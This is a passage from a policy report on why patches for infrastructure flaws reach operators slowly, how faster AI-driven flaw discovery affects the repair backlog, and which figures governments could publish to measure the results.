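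Makers of control systems test whether updates from companies such as Microsoft work with their products, and publish lists of the ones that do. An operator that installs an update before the maker has approved it may get no help from the maker if something fails. The operator therefore waits for one company to write the patch and another to test it.

Forescout found flaws in products that no longer have a supplier to repair them. Nobody will publish patches for these products, however quickly a model finds the flaws, and replacing a device may mean replacing whatever it controls.

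When a system cannot be patched without disrupting essential services, OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense* recommends that operators use other protective measures and verify that they work. In the router example, the power company could put a filter in front of each router to drop messages of the dangerous length. North American reliability rules allow for this. A utility must assess new security patches for its more important grid systems at least every 35 days, and then has another 35 days to either install each patch that applies or write a plan for reducing the risk. A company that plans and carries out those measures properly can be reasonably safe until its September outage.

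Companies that manage IT for others can also be slow to patch. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) cites an ENISA survey in which 45 per cent of these companies took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43 per cent had carried out no cybersecurity assessment in a full year. A bank that has handed its systems to one of them may be patched no faster than a power company with old industrial equipment, even though there is less reason for the delay.

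Automatic installation would shorten the delay, and ENISA expects that some providers of critical services may be pushed into it. But a faulty update could then reach everyone at once. In July 2024, a bad update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Automatic patching makes sense for a bank's office laptops, but a substation needs an engineer who can stop the update.

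### An illustration of a growing backlog

Suppose, using invented numbers, that maintainers and suppliers receive reports of 100 confirmed flaws a month and repair 40. The backlog then grows by 60 a month.

| | Arrive each month | Repaired each month | Repaired in a year | Waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 40 | 480 | 720 |
| Discovery doubles | 200 | 40 | 480 | 1,920 |
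| Repair doubles | 100 | 80 | 960 | 240 |
| Both double | 200 | 80 | 960 | 1,440 |

If discovery alone doubles, no more flaws are repaired and the backlog after a year is 1,200 flaws larger. If repair alone doubles, another 480 flaws are fixed, which cuts the backlog by two-thirds. If both double, the backlog doubles too, because the gap between the two rates has doubled. To stop the backlog from growing in the starting case, repair would have to rise from 40 to 100 flaws a month.

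The flaws in the backlog were in the software before anyone found them, so a longer list does not by itself make the software weaker. Finding more flaws can improve security even if the number of repairs stays the same, provided that maintainers check carefully enough to tell which flaws are dangerous. Suppose a model finds 100 flaws a month, 10 of them dangerous, and maintainers can repair 40. If they repair flaws in random order, they fix about 4 dangerous ones a month, and still about 4 if a better model finds twice as many flaws. If they repair the dangerous ones first, they fix all 10 with the first model and all 20 with the better one.

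More repairs also mean more work for operators. If a power company installs patches during an outage every six months, and one in ten of the 240 patches released in that time applies to its equipment, it has 24 to install at each outage, or 48 if suppliers work twice as fast. Attackers learn about flaws from published patches, so those 48 flaws may be more dangerous to the company than they were before the patches appeared. The company gains from faster repair only if it can also test faster, schedule more outages or shield the equipment in the meantime.

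Markovic reports that the number of vulnerabilities published each month doubled in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited.

### Figures that governments could publish

Governments that have asked for access on behalf of their operators should be able to say what came of it. They would need to publish at least these figures for each programme:

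- **Checking:** how many issues the models raised, how many of these somebody assessed, and how many were real, false or duplicates.
- **Repair:** how many confirmed flaws have a patch, how long the typical patch took, and how many flaws are in products without a supplier.
- **Installation:** what share of the affected devices in each sector operators had patched, shielded or replaced after 30, 90 and 180 days.
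- **Attacks:** how many of the flaws attackers used, and whether they did so before the patch came out or while operators were still waiting to install it.

Developers, agencies and suppliers already have most of the figures on checking and repair. Installation figures are harder to get because many operators lack a complete list of their own devices. Regulators could begin with large banks and grid companies and publish totals by sector a few months late, so that attackers do not learn which company is behind.

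The European Union has some of the systems needed for this. Since 11 September, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report exploited flaws, and the EU's public database lists these flaws once a fix or other protection exists, if the manufacturer agrees. But most flaws that models find are never reported this way, because nobody is known to have exploited them. The European Commission also planned to start a pilot campaign by the end of 2026 that would use AI to speed up the patching of critical open-source software, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. The campaign would match organisations with maintainers who need support. The Commission could record how long each project took to fix flaws before and after it had a sponsor.

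Even good figures of this kind would leave some doubt about whether access caused the repairs, because well-run operators are more likely to apply and would probably have patched quickly anyway. A government with more applicants than it can help could address this by choosing among them by lot. If 200 water utilities ask for a model and an engineer, and there is money for 100, it could compare how many dangerous flaws the chosen utilities and the others had fixed six months later.
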